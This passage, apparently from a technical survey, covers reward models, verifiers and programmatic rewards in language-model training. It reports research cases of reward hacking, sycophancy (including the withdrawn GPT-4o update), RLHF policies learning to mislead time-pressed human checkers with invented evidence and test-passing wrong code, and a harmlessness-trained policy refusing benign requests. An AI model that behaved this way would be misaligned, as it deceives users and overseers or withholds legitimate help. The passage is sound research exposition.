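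One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how much the original policy practiced between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. With more practice, the original policy improved but the fresh policy did worse. At 8 million steps, nearly all the compared clips showed good running. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore had too little data on bad running, which is all a fresh policy can do at first.

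Fu and colleagues had observed a similar problem with discriminators, which may stop penalizing a mistake once the policy stops making it. The original policy's success can hide a reward model's errors, because that policy never visits the states where the reward model is wrong.

The mechanism is easier to see in a smaller task, where two rooms are joined by a doorway and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy rarely left that room, so hardly any comparisons covered the outer one, and some reward models happened to give squares there the highest reward. Fresh policies went to those squares and earned almost nothing. With a single reward model, some fresh policies did much better than the originals and almost as many did much worse, but when five reward models were averaged, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original.

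Both tasks are simple, and McKinney and colleagues don't claim that the same fix would work on larger ones. In the two-room task, training the original policy for longer caused no clear increase in failures. The experiments still show that a well-behaved policy is poor evidence that the reward model used to train it is correct.

### Ensembles of reward models

Averaging helped in the two-room task because the five models made different guesses about the outer room. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out that averaging still offers little protection against one badly wrong model. They propose two ways to combine the scores more cautiously. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score in the ensemble. Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a chosen weight.

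Suppose three reward models score answer A at 1, 1 and 4, where the 4 is an error, and all three score answer B at 1.5. Averaging the scores puts A ahead, 2 to 1.5, but taking the lowest score puts B ahead, 1.5 to 1. The uncertainty penalty, with a weight of 0.5, also puts B ahead, 1.5 to 1, because it subtracts 1 from A's average, since A's scores have a variance of 2, and nothing from B's.

Neither cautious rule helps when all the members overrate the same answer. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this happens in practice. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the later training on comparisons. Even so, the members shared some errors, and policies learned to exploit them. In the extreme case, every member learns from the same mislabeled comparisons, so they all agree and the measured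 uncertainty is low where it should be high.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that ensembles also need extra memory and computation, even when each member is only a small set of parameters added to a shared language model.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

A preference for longer answers is the most familiar bias in reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets and found that most of the increase in reward during reinforcement learning came from longer answers. When they used only length as the reward, with no reward model, they reproduced most of the improvement over supervised tuning. The improvement was therefore partly an artifact of how people or models judged the answers.

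Length bias can combine both causes of over-optimization. People may choose a longer answer because it looks thorough, in which case the label is wrong. Even when the label is right because the longer answer contains more useful information, the reward model may learn to reward padding. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective. This changed how much the win rate improved at a given KL divergence, but over-optimization remained and may have become worse.

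Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes more directly from the labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. They also found that people comparing answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over a correct one. Selecting answers by reward model score sometimes made them less truthful.

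In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations and a small user trial, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI, which had no test specifically for sycophancy in its launch process, released the update despite their comments.

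The new ratings came from real users and concerned recent answers, so old comparisons can't explain this failure. Users who pressed thumbs-up presumably did like those answers, but their immediate reactions were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted the model to do.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can make people worse at judging a model's answers. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage or to a programming problem, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. After RLHF, people accepted more of the answers, but no more of them were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some answers about the passages cited invented evidence, and some wrong programs passed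 the simple tests evaluators wrote.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Training on the verdicts of a judge who catches only obvious mistakes removes those and leaves the hidden ones. The time limit matters a great deal, since people would catch more bugs if they had an afternoon for each program. But labelers for commercial systems also work under time pressure, and a language model can write text much faster than people can check it.

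It's sometimes hard to tell whether a failure comes from the human labels or from how the reward model generalizes from them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports on policies trained to be harmless with a reward model fitted to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. When harmlessness counted for most of the reward, the policies refused harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model not used in training penalized them. The labels may be the cause, since Bai and colleagues had reported that crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers when judging harm. But the labels may also have sensibly favored refusing dangerous requests, and the reward model may have wrongly generalized this to harmless ones. The second reward model's scores reveal the disagreement but can't determine which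 explanation is right.

### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons that weren't in its training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of this kind, with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. For these, a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

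The best reward model tested on RewardBench 2 in 2025 scored 84% overall, but only 66% on judging whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u." Scores averaged about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in practice. When 113 reward models each chose among 16 answers per prompt, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so the benchmark is a good guide for best-of-n. They also trained a policy with PPO using each of 17 reward models. There the scores helped only to rule out the worst reward models, since those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies.

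Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, though both starting models descended from the same version of Llama. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and those used for PPO also hurt results. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own policy instead of downloading that reward model.

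Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why accuracy can't be enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient also depends on the gaps between them. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, scores of 3 and 1 gave an average gradient of 0.5. Scores of 1.01 and 1 rank the answers in the same order but give an average gradient of only 0.0025.

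A developer could multiply all the scores by 200, but that fails if the reward model gives widely different scores to answers the policy almost never writes and nearly identical scores to those it usually writes. The relevant measure is therefore the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues prove that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse of its cube root. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound by a factor of 10. The same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

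They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong public reward model as the true reward and putting all rewards on the same scale. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They also made an artificial reward model that keeps the true ranking but squeezes most of the scores together.

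| Reward | Variance over the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

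The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned reward models even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance and at −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

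These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one is much of the reason accuracy did poorly. They also describe the beginning of training. With longer training, the learned reward models produced smaller additional gains, and the true reward could start to fall. Accuracy limits how much a policy can safely be optimized, and variance affects how quickly it improves. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. This is consistent with the difference Malik and colleagues found between best-of-n and PPO.

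Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, go further and show that some mistakes in a reward can help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.2, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In their simplified model, each answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the average:

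$$\text{best: } 0.01 \times 1.62 \approx 0.016, \qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.2 \times 1.42 \approx 0.28$$

The probability of the mediocre answer grows about 17 times as fast as that of the best answer, and the mediocre answer soon dominates. Once the policy almost always gives the mediocre answer, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the policy can take arbitrarily long to move away from it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight toward the best answer. Other mistakes, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces, make little difference.

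Shang and colleagues used this to improve the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if all the worse answers still score below the policy's average, since training won't favor those answers anyway. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. As of 2026, the only reliable way to tell whether a reward model trains a given policy well is to train the policy and judge the result independently of that reward model.

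### Refreshing the reward model

The direct remedy for extrapolation errors is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If the total distance $d$ is split into $k$ equal rounds with a new reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score rises by

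$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the illustration above, with $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, four rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula must break down when the rounds become too short. The formula also predicts that adding rounds would not reduce the loss from noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with a policy of 410 million parameters. Most of the reward models had 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each of four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, pushing the policy to a KL divergence above about 200 drove its gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at that distance. The extra rounds helped, but less than a simple extrapolation of the formula would suggest, because the gains leveled off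 after three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a sample of constant size. In the 2017 Atari runs, by contrast, the reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one, though ensembles became more competitive when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

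Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimization, even with a better reward model. By then, its answers varied too little to include better ones for the new reward model to reinforce.

In these experiments, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the results don't show the effect of labeling errors. Earlier work suggests that collecting new comparisons won't fix those errors. Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer learned to copy whole sentences despite a steady supply of new comparisons, presumably because labelers took the same shortcut in those. Wen and colleagues' findings suggest that new comparisons could even make the problem worse. If people accept more wrong answers from a trained policy than from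 an untrained one, comparisons of the trained policy's answers will contain more errors than the original dataset did.

Labeling errors call for better judgments instead, as when OpenAI added white lines to the robot hand's scene.

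## Verifiers trained to judge correctness (2021–2026)

Solutions are easiest to judge accurately when the question has a known answer. Someone comparing two solutions to an algebra problem may prefer the clearer one even if its answer is wrong. A program avoids this error by checking each final number against the answer key and labeling the solution right or wrong. A verifier is a model trained on such labels to estimate whether a solution is correct, so it can be used on new problems that have no answer key.

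A verifier is trained with the same classification loss as a GAN discriminator, but its labels record whether a solution is correct instead of where it came from. Given two wrong answers, a verifier can assign each a near-zero probability of being correct. A reward model can rank them but can't indicate that both are wrong, because its scores have meaning only relative to each other.

### One hundred attempts per problem

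Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle school student should be able to solve. They trained a verifier as follows:

1. Train a generator on the written solutions for two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label them by their final answers.
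3. Train a separate verifier on these labels for one pass.

At test time, the generator produces 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picks one. The generator is trained for only two passes over the data because further training makes its samples too similar, which lowers the chance that any of the 100 is right.

With enough training data, the verifier improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, roughly the ratio between the study's two main models (175 billion and 6 billion parameters). The comparison leaves out the extra computation needed to write and score 100 solutions instead of one. With little training data, the verifier didn't help. Cobbe and colleagues think it memorized answers before it could learn what correct reasoning looks like.

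The verifier worked better when it made a prediction after every token instead of only at the end. Each token gets the whole solution's label, so the best prediction partway through is the probability that the solution will be correct. This makes the verifier a value function for a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

With the 6-billion-parameter models, results improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then got worse. This is over-optimization under best-of-n: a larger pool of samples is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores above all the right ones.

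### Right answers from wrong steps

A solution can also reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model is asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly worked out six per day, then claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied to get the right answer, 12. A label based on the final answer marks the whole solution as correct.

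Uesato and colleagues compared such outcome labels with process labels, which cover each step. Annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. After each step of a solution, the outcome verifier predicts whether the final answer will be right, and the process verifier predicts whether the steps so far are right.

The table gives two error rates for a 70-billion-parameter generator that writes 96 solutions per problem. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the reasoning error is the share that contain at least one wrong step. Reinforcement learning here means sampling many solutions, selecting good ones and training on them by maximum likelihood.

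| Generator's training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, on written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Likelihood, on written solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Likelihood, on written solutions | Process verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, selecting by final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
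| Reinforcement learning, selecting by final answer | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, selecting by outcome verifier | Outcome verifier | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The process verifier did only slightly better than the outcome verifier, and the annotators disagreed too often for the difference in reasoning error to mean much. The two performed similarly partly because the outcome verifier had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answer, which it was trained to predict, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally.

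The last two rows of the table are more surprising. The outcome verifier learned only from the labels of a program that checked final answers, yet selecting training solutions by the verifier's scores more than halved the reasoning error compared with selecting them by the program's check. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may depend on mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. An assistant rated on user satisfaction, by contrast, could get a good rating by manipulating the user.

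A system can also use a verifier's probability to decide when not to answer. Uesato and colleagues reduced the final-answer error of the system in the third row from 14.1% to 2.7% by withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest scores.

### Step labels for harder problems

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. Annotators marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting.

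The two verifiers learned from different solutions. The outcome verifier trained on about ten times as many, sampled at random. For the process verifier, Lightman and colleagues mostly had people label solutions that the current verifier scored highly but whose final answer was wrong. This focused the labeling on the verifier's false positives, much as Christiano and colleagues chose clips on which their reward models disagreed. In smaller experiments where both kinds of verifier trained on the same solutions, step labels still gave better results.

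Process labels may have helped more on MATH than on GSM8K because MATH solutions are longer. If a ten-step solution fails, the outcome label doesn't show which step was wrong.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining their step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each then scores 0.60, while one with three steps at 0.8 each scores 0.51. Using the lowest step score instead gives 0.95 and 0.8. Multiplication penalizes every additional step, so it can favor short solutions.

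### Labeling steps by sampling completions

Step labels from people are expensive because the annotators have to understand the mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a language model that completes each partial solution several times. If $a_j$ is the final answer of the $j$-th of $N$ completions and $a^*$ is the known answer, a step's soft label is the share of completions that get it right:

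$$y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

The hard label is 1 if at least one completion is right and 0 otherwise. If three of eight completions are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

SeqGAN scored unfinished texts in almost the same way, by averaging a discriminator's scores over random completions. But it used the average directly as a reward and had to sample new completions throughout training. Math-Shepherd replaced the discriminator with an answer check and used the averages as labels to train a verifier, which could then score a step without any completions. Wang and colleagues say that Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, inspired their method.

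The labels measure whether the completing model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 5% of its completions, the hard label is wrongly 1 with probability $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$ for four completions and 0.34 for eight. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand, the hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions and less accurate with more. A correct step can also get a low label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

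A verifier used to guide a search may do better to predict whether a partial solution will reach the correct answer than whether its steps so far are valid, since valid steps don't always lead there. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that a verifier trained to judge complete solutions may overlook where an incomplete one is heading.

Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and the hard labels for their main experiments. A verifier based on the language model Llemma 34B chose among 256 solutions generated by Llama 2 70B for each of 500 MATH problems. It reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for majority voting. They also trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using a smaller version of the verifier to give a reward after every step. This raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to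 33.0%, while PPO with an outcome verifier raised it to 31.3%.

In one example from a Hungarian school exam, step scores helped identify the correct solution. The outcome verifier gave 0.73 to a correct solution and 0.84 to one that added six numbers incorrectly. The process verifier gave the incorrect addition 0.53 and several later steps 0.38, so it ranked the correct solution higher.

### Finding the faulty step

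A verifier can choose well among 256 solutions without locating any mistakes, since it only has to score a correct solution highest. ProcessBench, a test from 2024, directly measures whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that in the ProcessBench study, existing process verifiers usually failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General-purpose language models prompted to critique each step did better.

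That result applied to the verifiers of 2024, but the concern persists. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains a verifier for laboratory protocols, cites ProcessBench and a similar test, PRMBench, as reasons to compare learned step verifiers with instructed language models. Newer training methods, such as the one in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), combine step labels with outcome labels and are evaluated with ProcessBench, best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

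Most of this work still concerns formal reasoning, as *PRO-Step* (2026) notes. When a system answers questions from retrieved documents, each step must be both logically valid and supported by the documents, so a verifier trained on mathematics covers only the first requirement.

Process verifiers are also vulnerable to reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can exploit regularities in the verifier without reasoning any better. One response is to get more reliable labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that trains step verifiers on labels from formal verification tools instead of human annotators. Even with better labels, a verifier can misjudge steps unlike those in its training data.

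### How false positives limit repeated sampling

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 20% of a generator's 1,000 solutions are correct, the verifier accepts 180 correct solutions and 80 wrong ones, so about 69% of the accepted solutions are correct. On a harder problem where only 2% are correct, it accepts 18 correct solutions and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the accepted solutions are correct. The verifier's error rates are the same on both problems, so acceptance multiplies the odds of correctness by nine each time, but those odds start much lower on the harder problem.

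Sampling repeatedly until the verifier accepts a solution doesn't improve these figures. An accepted solution to the harder problem has a 16% chance of being correct whether it was the first sample or the thousandth. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this limits accuracy no matter how much computation is used.

They measured the ceiling on programming problems. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, as the verifier, and the much larger test set of HumanEval+ to determine which accepted programs were correct. Unit tests are programs rather than learned verifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One program, which was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, wrongly converted decimals to integers but was accepted because the original tests contained only integers.

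Weaker models produced false positives more often. For several of them, programs that passed the original tests were less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. Even with unlimited attempts, these models couldn't match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt.

If wrong answers are costly, the best number of attempts can be very small. Take 100 problems, half of them with a 20% success rate and half with 2%, and the verifier described above. The system submits the first accepted solution, gains a point if it is correct and loses a point if it isn't:

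| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct submissions | Wrong submissions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 38.4 | 44.6 | −6.2 |
| Unlimited | 42.4 | 57.6 | −15.2 |

Stroebl and colleagues found that easier problems get an accepted solution early, so later attempts go increasingly to the hard ones, where most accepted solutions are wrong. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Extra attempts do no harm if there is no penalty for mistakes. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof also removes the limit on how many attempts are useful.

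The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples has a different cause. Their verifier ranked the solutions, and picking the top-scoring one from a larger pool can give a worse answer even on a single problem. With a fixed accept-or-reject rule, accuracy on each problem stays the same as samples are added, and only the mix of problems gets worse.

False positives also matter for training, because many reasoning models learn from sampled solutions that a verifier has accepted. In the example above, 84% of the accepted solutions to the harder problem would be incorrect training examples.

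### Is checking easier than solving?

Cobbe and colleagues justified their method partly by saying that verification is generally simpler than generation. This is true of some problems, such as factoring. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search, while checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. But to check a word problem's answer given without any steps, a verifier would have to solve the problem again. Written steps make checking easier, which fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that outcome verifiers learn to judge steps. On a question of fact, such as an obscure poet's year of birth, a model that doesn't know the answer is unlikely to recognize it.

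Evidence from learned verifiers is mixed on whether checking a solution takes less capability than generating one. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This might suggest that it does, but they suspected that the small verifier relied on rough cues that happened to separate one generator's good solutions from its bad ones.

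Wang and colleagues' results support that suspicion. When they compared model sizes, verifiers much smaller than the generator chose worse answers than a majority vote, which needs no verifier. They saw a similar reversal when PPO improved the generator. Before PPO, their Mistral-based verifier beat majority voting on MATH by 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterward, the same verifier lost by 41.1% to 42.3%.

A verifier's advantage therefore depends on the generator it checks, and training the generator can remove that advantage. After training, the generator makes fewer of the mistakes that the verifier could recognize, and finding the remaining ones may take as much skill as solving the problem.

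### A value function as the only reward

Many recent systems for training reasoning models have dropped the value function to save memory and avoid instability. Li, Li and colleagues instead gave it a larger role in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026). A value function trained on correct-or-incorrect rewards makes the same kind of prediction as Cobbe and colleagues' token-by-token verifier, so its value at the last token can be used to judge the finished solution.

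The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO for 800 steps, using a program to label 563,200 solutions for correctness. Then they froze the value function and continued training the policy from a slightly earlier checkpoint without labels. They used the frozen function's value at the end of each solution as the reward and its values at earlier tokens as the baseline. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the frozen value function scored the correct one higher about 84% of the time.

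Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, it also tended to give longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, the policy exploited this bias by almost ceasing to reason. Its solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and the gap between their average score and their true success rate grew from 0.19 to 0.70. Accuracy on test problems had fallen by 17 percentage points at step 100 and by 32 at step 230.

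Li and colleagues tried to remove the bias by subtracting a correction for length. Long solutions really are wrong more often, so they estimated the correction separately among correct and incorrect solutions to preserve that information. With the full correction, the policy drifted the other way and wrote solutions that were 34% longer. Its accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of PPO with real labels. Accuracy then fell to 16.2%, and by the end the average solution stated its answer 68 times.

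The drift stopped when they also converted the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward, with a threshold of about 0.52. Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 then no longer increased the reward. Over more than 300 steps, solution length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Bai and colleagues' clamped labels similarly limited what a policy could gain from extreme scores.

Li and colleagues describe the result as matching PPO with real labels. Across four test sets, the policy averaged 41.1%, compared with 41.8% for PPO with labels. But both started from 40.0%, so the experiment compares gains of only 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. The frozen reward also increasingly overestimated how many solutions were correct. By step 300, the share it accepted was about 5 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

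The frozen value function became unreliable when the policy's output changed more. With solutions limited to 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% finished, and only 21% of those scored above the threshold were correct. Training on the function's scores under that limit lowered test accuracy from 49.1% to 39.1%.

The method still needs labels, but at an earlier stage. A 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, but training the value function had taken about 900, so the method saves compute overall only if the value function is reused for many runs. All the experiments used one small model and trained it only on math problems, for which a program could have checked every answer anyway.

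## Programs that check answers in place of a learned critic (2024–2026)

From late 2024, many developers of reasoning models used a program instead of a learned critic to compute the reward. A program that checks whether an answer matches the correct one has no learned weaknesses for a policy to exploit, and developers don't have to retrain it as the policy improves. But this method works only for tasks with a checkable result, and the programs also make mistakes.

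### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the RLHF objective and put a checking function $v$ in place of the reward model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,v(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

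Other researchers had already trained language models this way on mathematics alone. Lambert and colleagues made this method the last stage in training a general chatbot, after DPO. They used about 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions with constraints that code can test, such as a minimum number of words. For a GSM8K problem, a program takes the last number in the response and compares it with the reference answer.

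The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. Its average over 12 benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.1 points.

When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the program's reward, results got noisier and GSM8K accuracy was lower. But they trained with PPO, and its value function worked best when it started as a copy of a reward model.

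They also saw over-optimization. With a weaker KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average benchmark score usually dropped. This can happen even if the program grades every answer correctly, because the reward covers only tasks the program can check.

### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much larger demonstration. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero from a pretrained language model without first showing it written solutions. Its reward was the sum of the scores from two checks. The accuracy check compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran submitted code against test cases. The format check tested whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags.

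Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, both those that judge final answers and those that judge single steps, for two reasons. First, they had observed that policies exploit such models in large-scale training. Second, retraining the models to keep up would take a great deal of computation and complicate the pipeline. Christiano and colleagues did retrain their reward model in 2017, but they were training behaviors such as a backflip, which they had no program to recognize.

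Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote more than 5 million answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became longer, and it increasingly reviewed its own work, although the reward depended only on the answer and the format.

R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which neither check penalized. For the released model, R1, the team added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance.

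The DeepSeek team also brought back reward models for general requests. It trained one to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and another to score safety, using responses labeled safe or unsafe. It used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking.

In that final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 95.4 to 97.3, since earlier stages had already concentrated on reasoning. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement people would notice, because the labels for the helpfulness reward model came from a prompt in ArenaHard's format.

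The choice of checker also determined which tasks the model was trained on. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to check. They describe scaling up reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable reward.

### Group relative policy optimization

Guo and colleagues trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value function with a comparison among answers to the same question:

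1. Sample a group of answers to one question. R1's groups had 16.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of every token in that answer.
4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, with a KL penalty added to the loss.

Suppose a group has four answers, and a program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each incorrect one. If only the first is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The first answer's advantage is $0.75/0.43 \approx 1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. The other cases work the same way:

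| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one, but a group in which every answer gets the same reward provides no training signal about correctness. If the policy solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 92% of groups of four contain no correct answer, as do 72% of groups of 16.

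People sometimes describe GRPO as reinforcement learning without a critic, which blurs two separate choices. GRPO removes the value function, while using a program checker removes the reward model. Developers have used all four combinations:

| Source of the reward | With a value function (PPO) | Without one (GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | InstructGPT | R1's last 400 steps, on general requests |
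| Program checker | Tülu 3 | R1-Zero |

DeepSeek dropped the value function partly because it is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. A value function also has to predict the outcome from an unfinished answer, which is especially hard when the model may later correct a mistake and start again. Neither reason was related to reward hacking.

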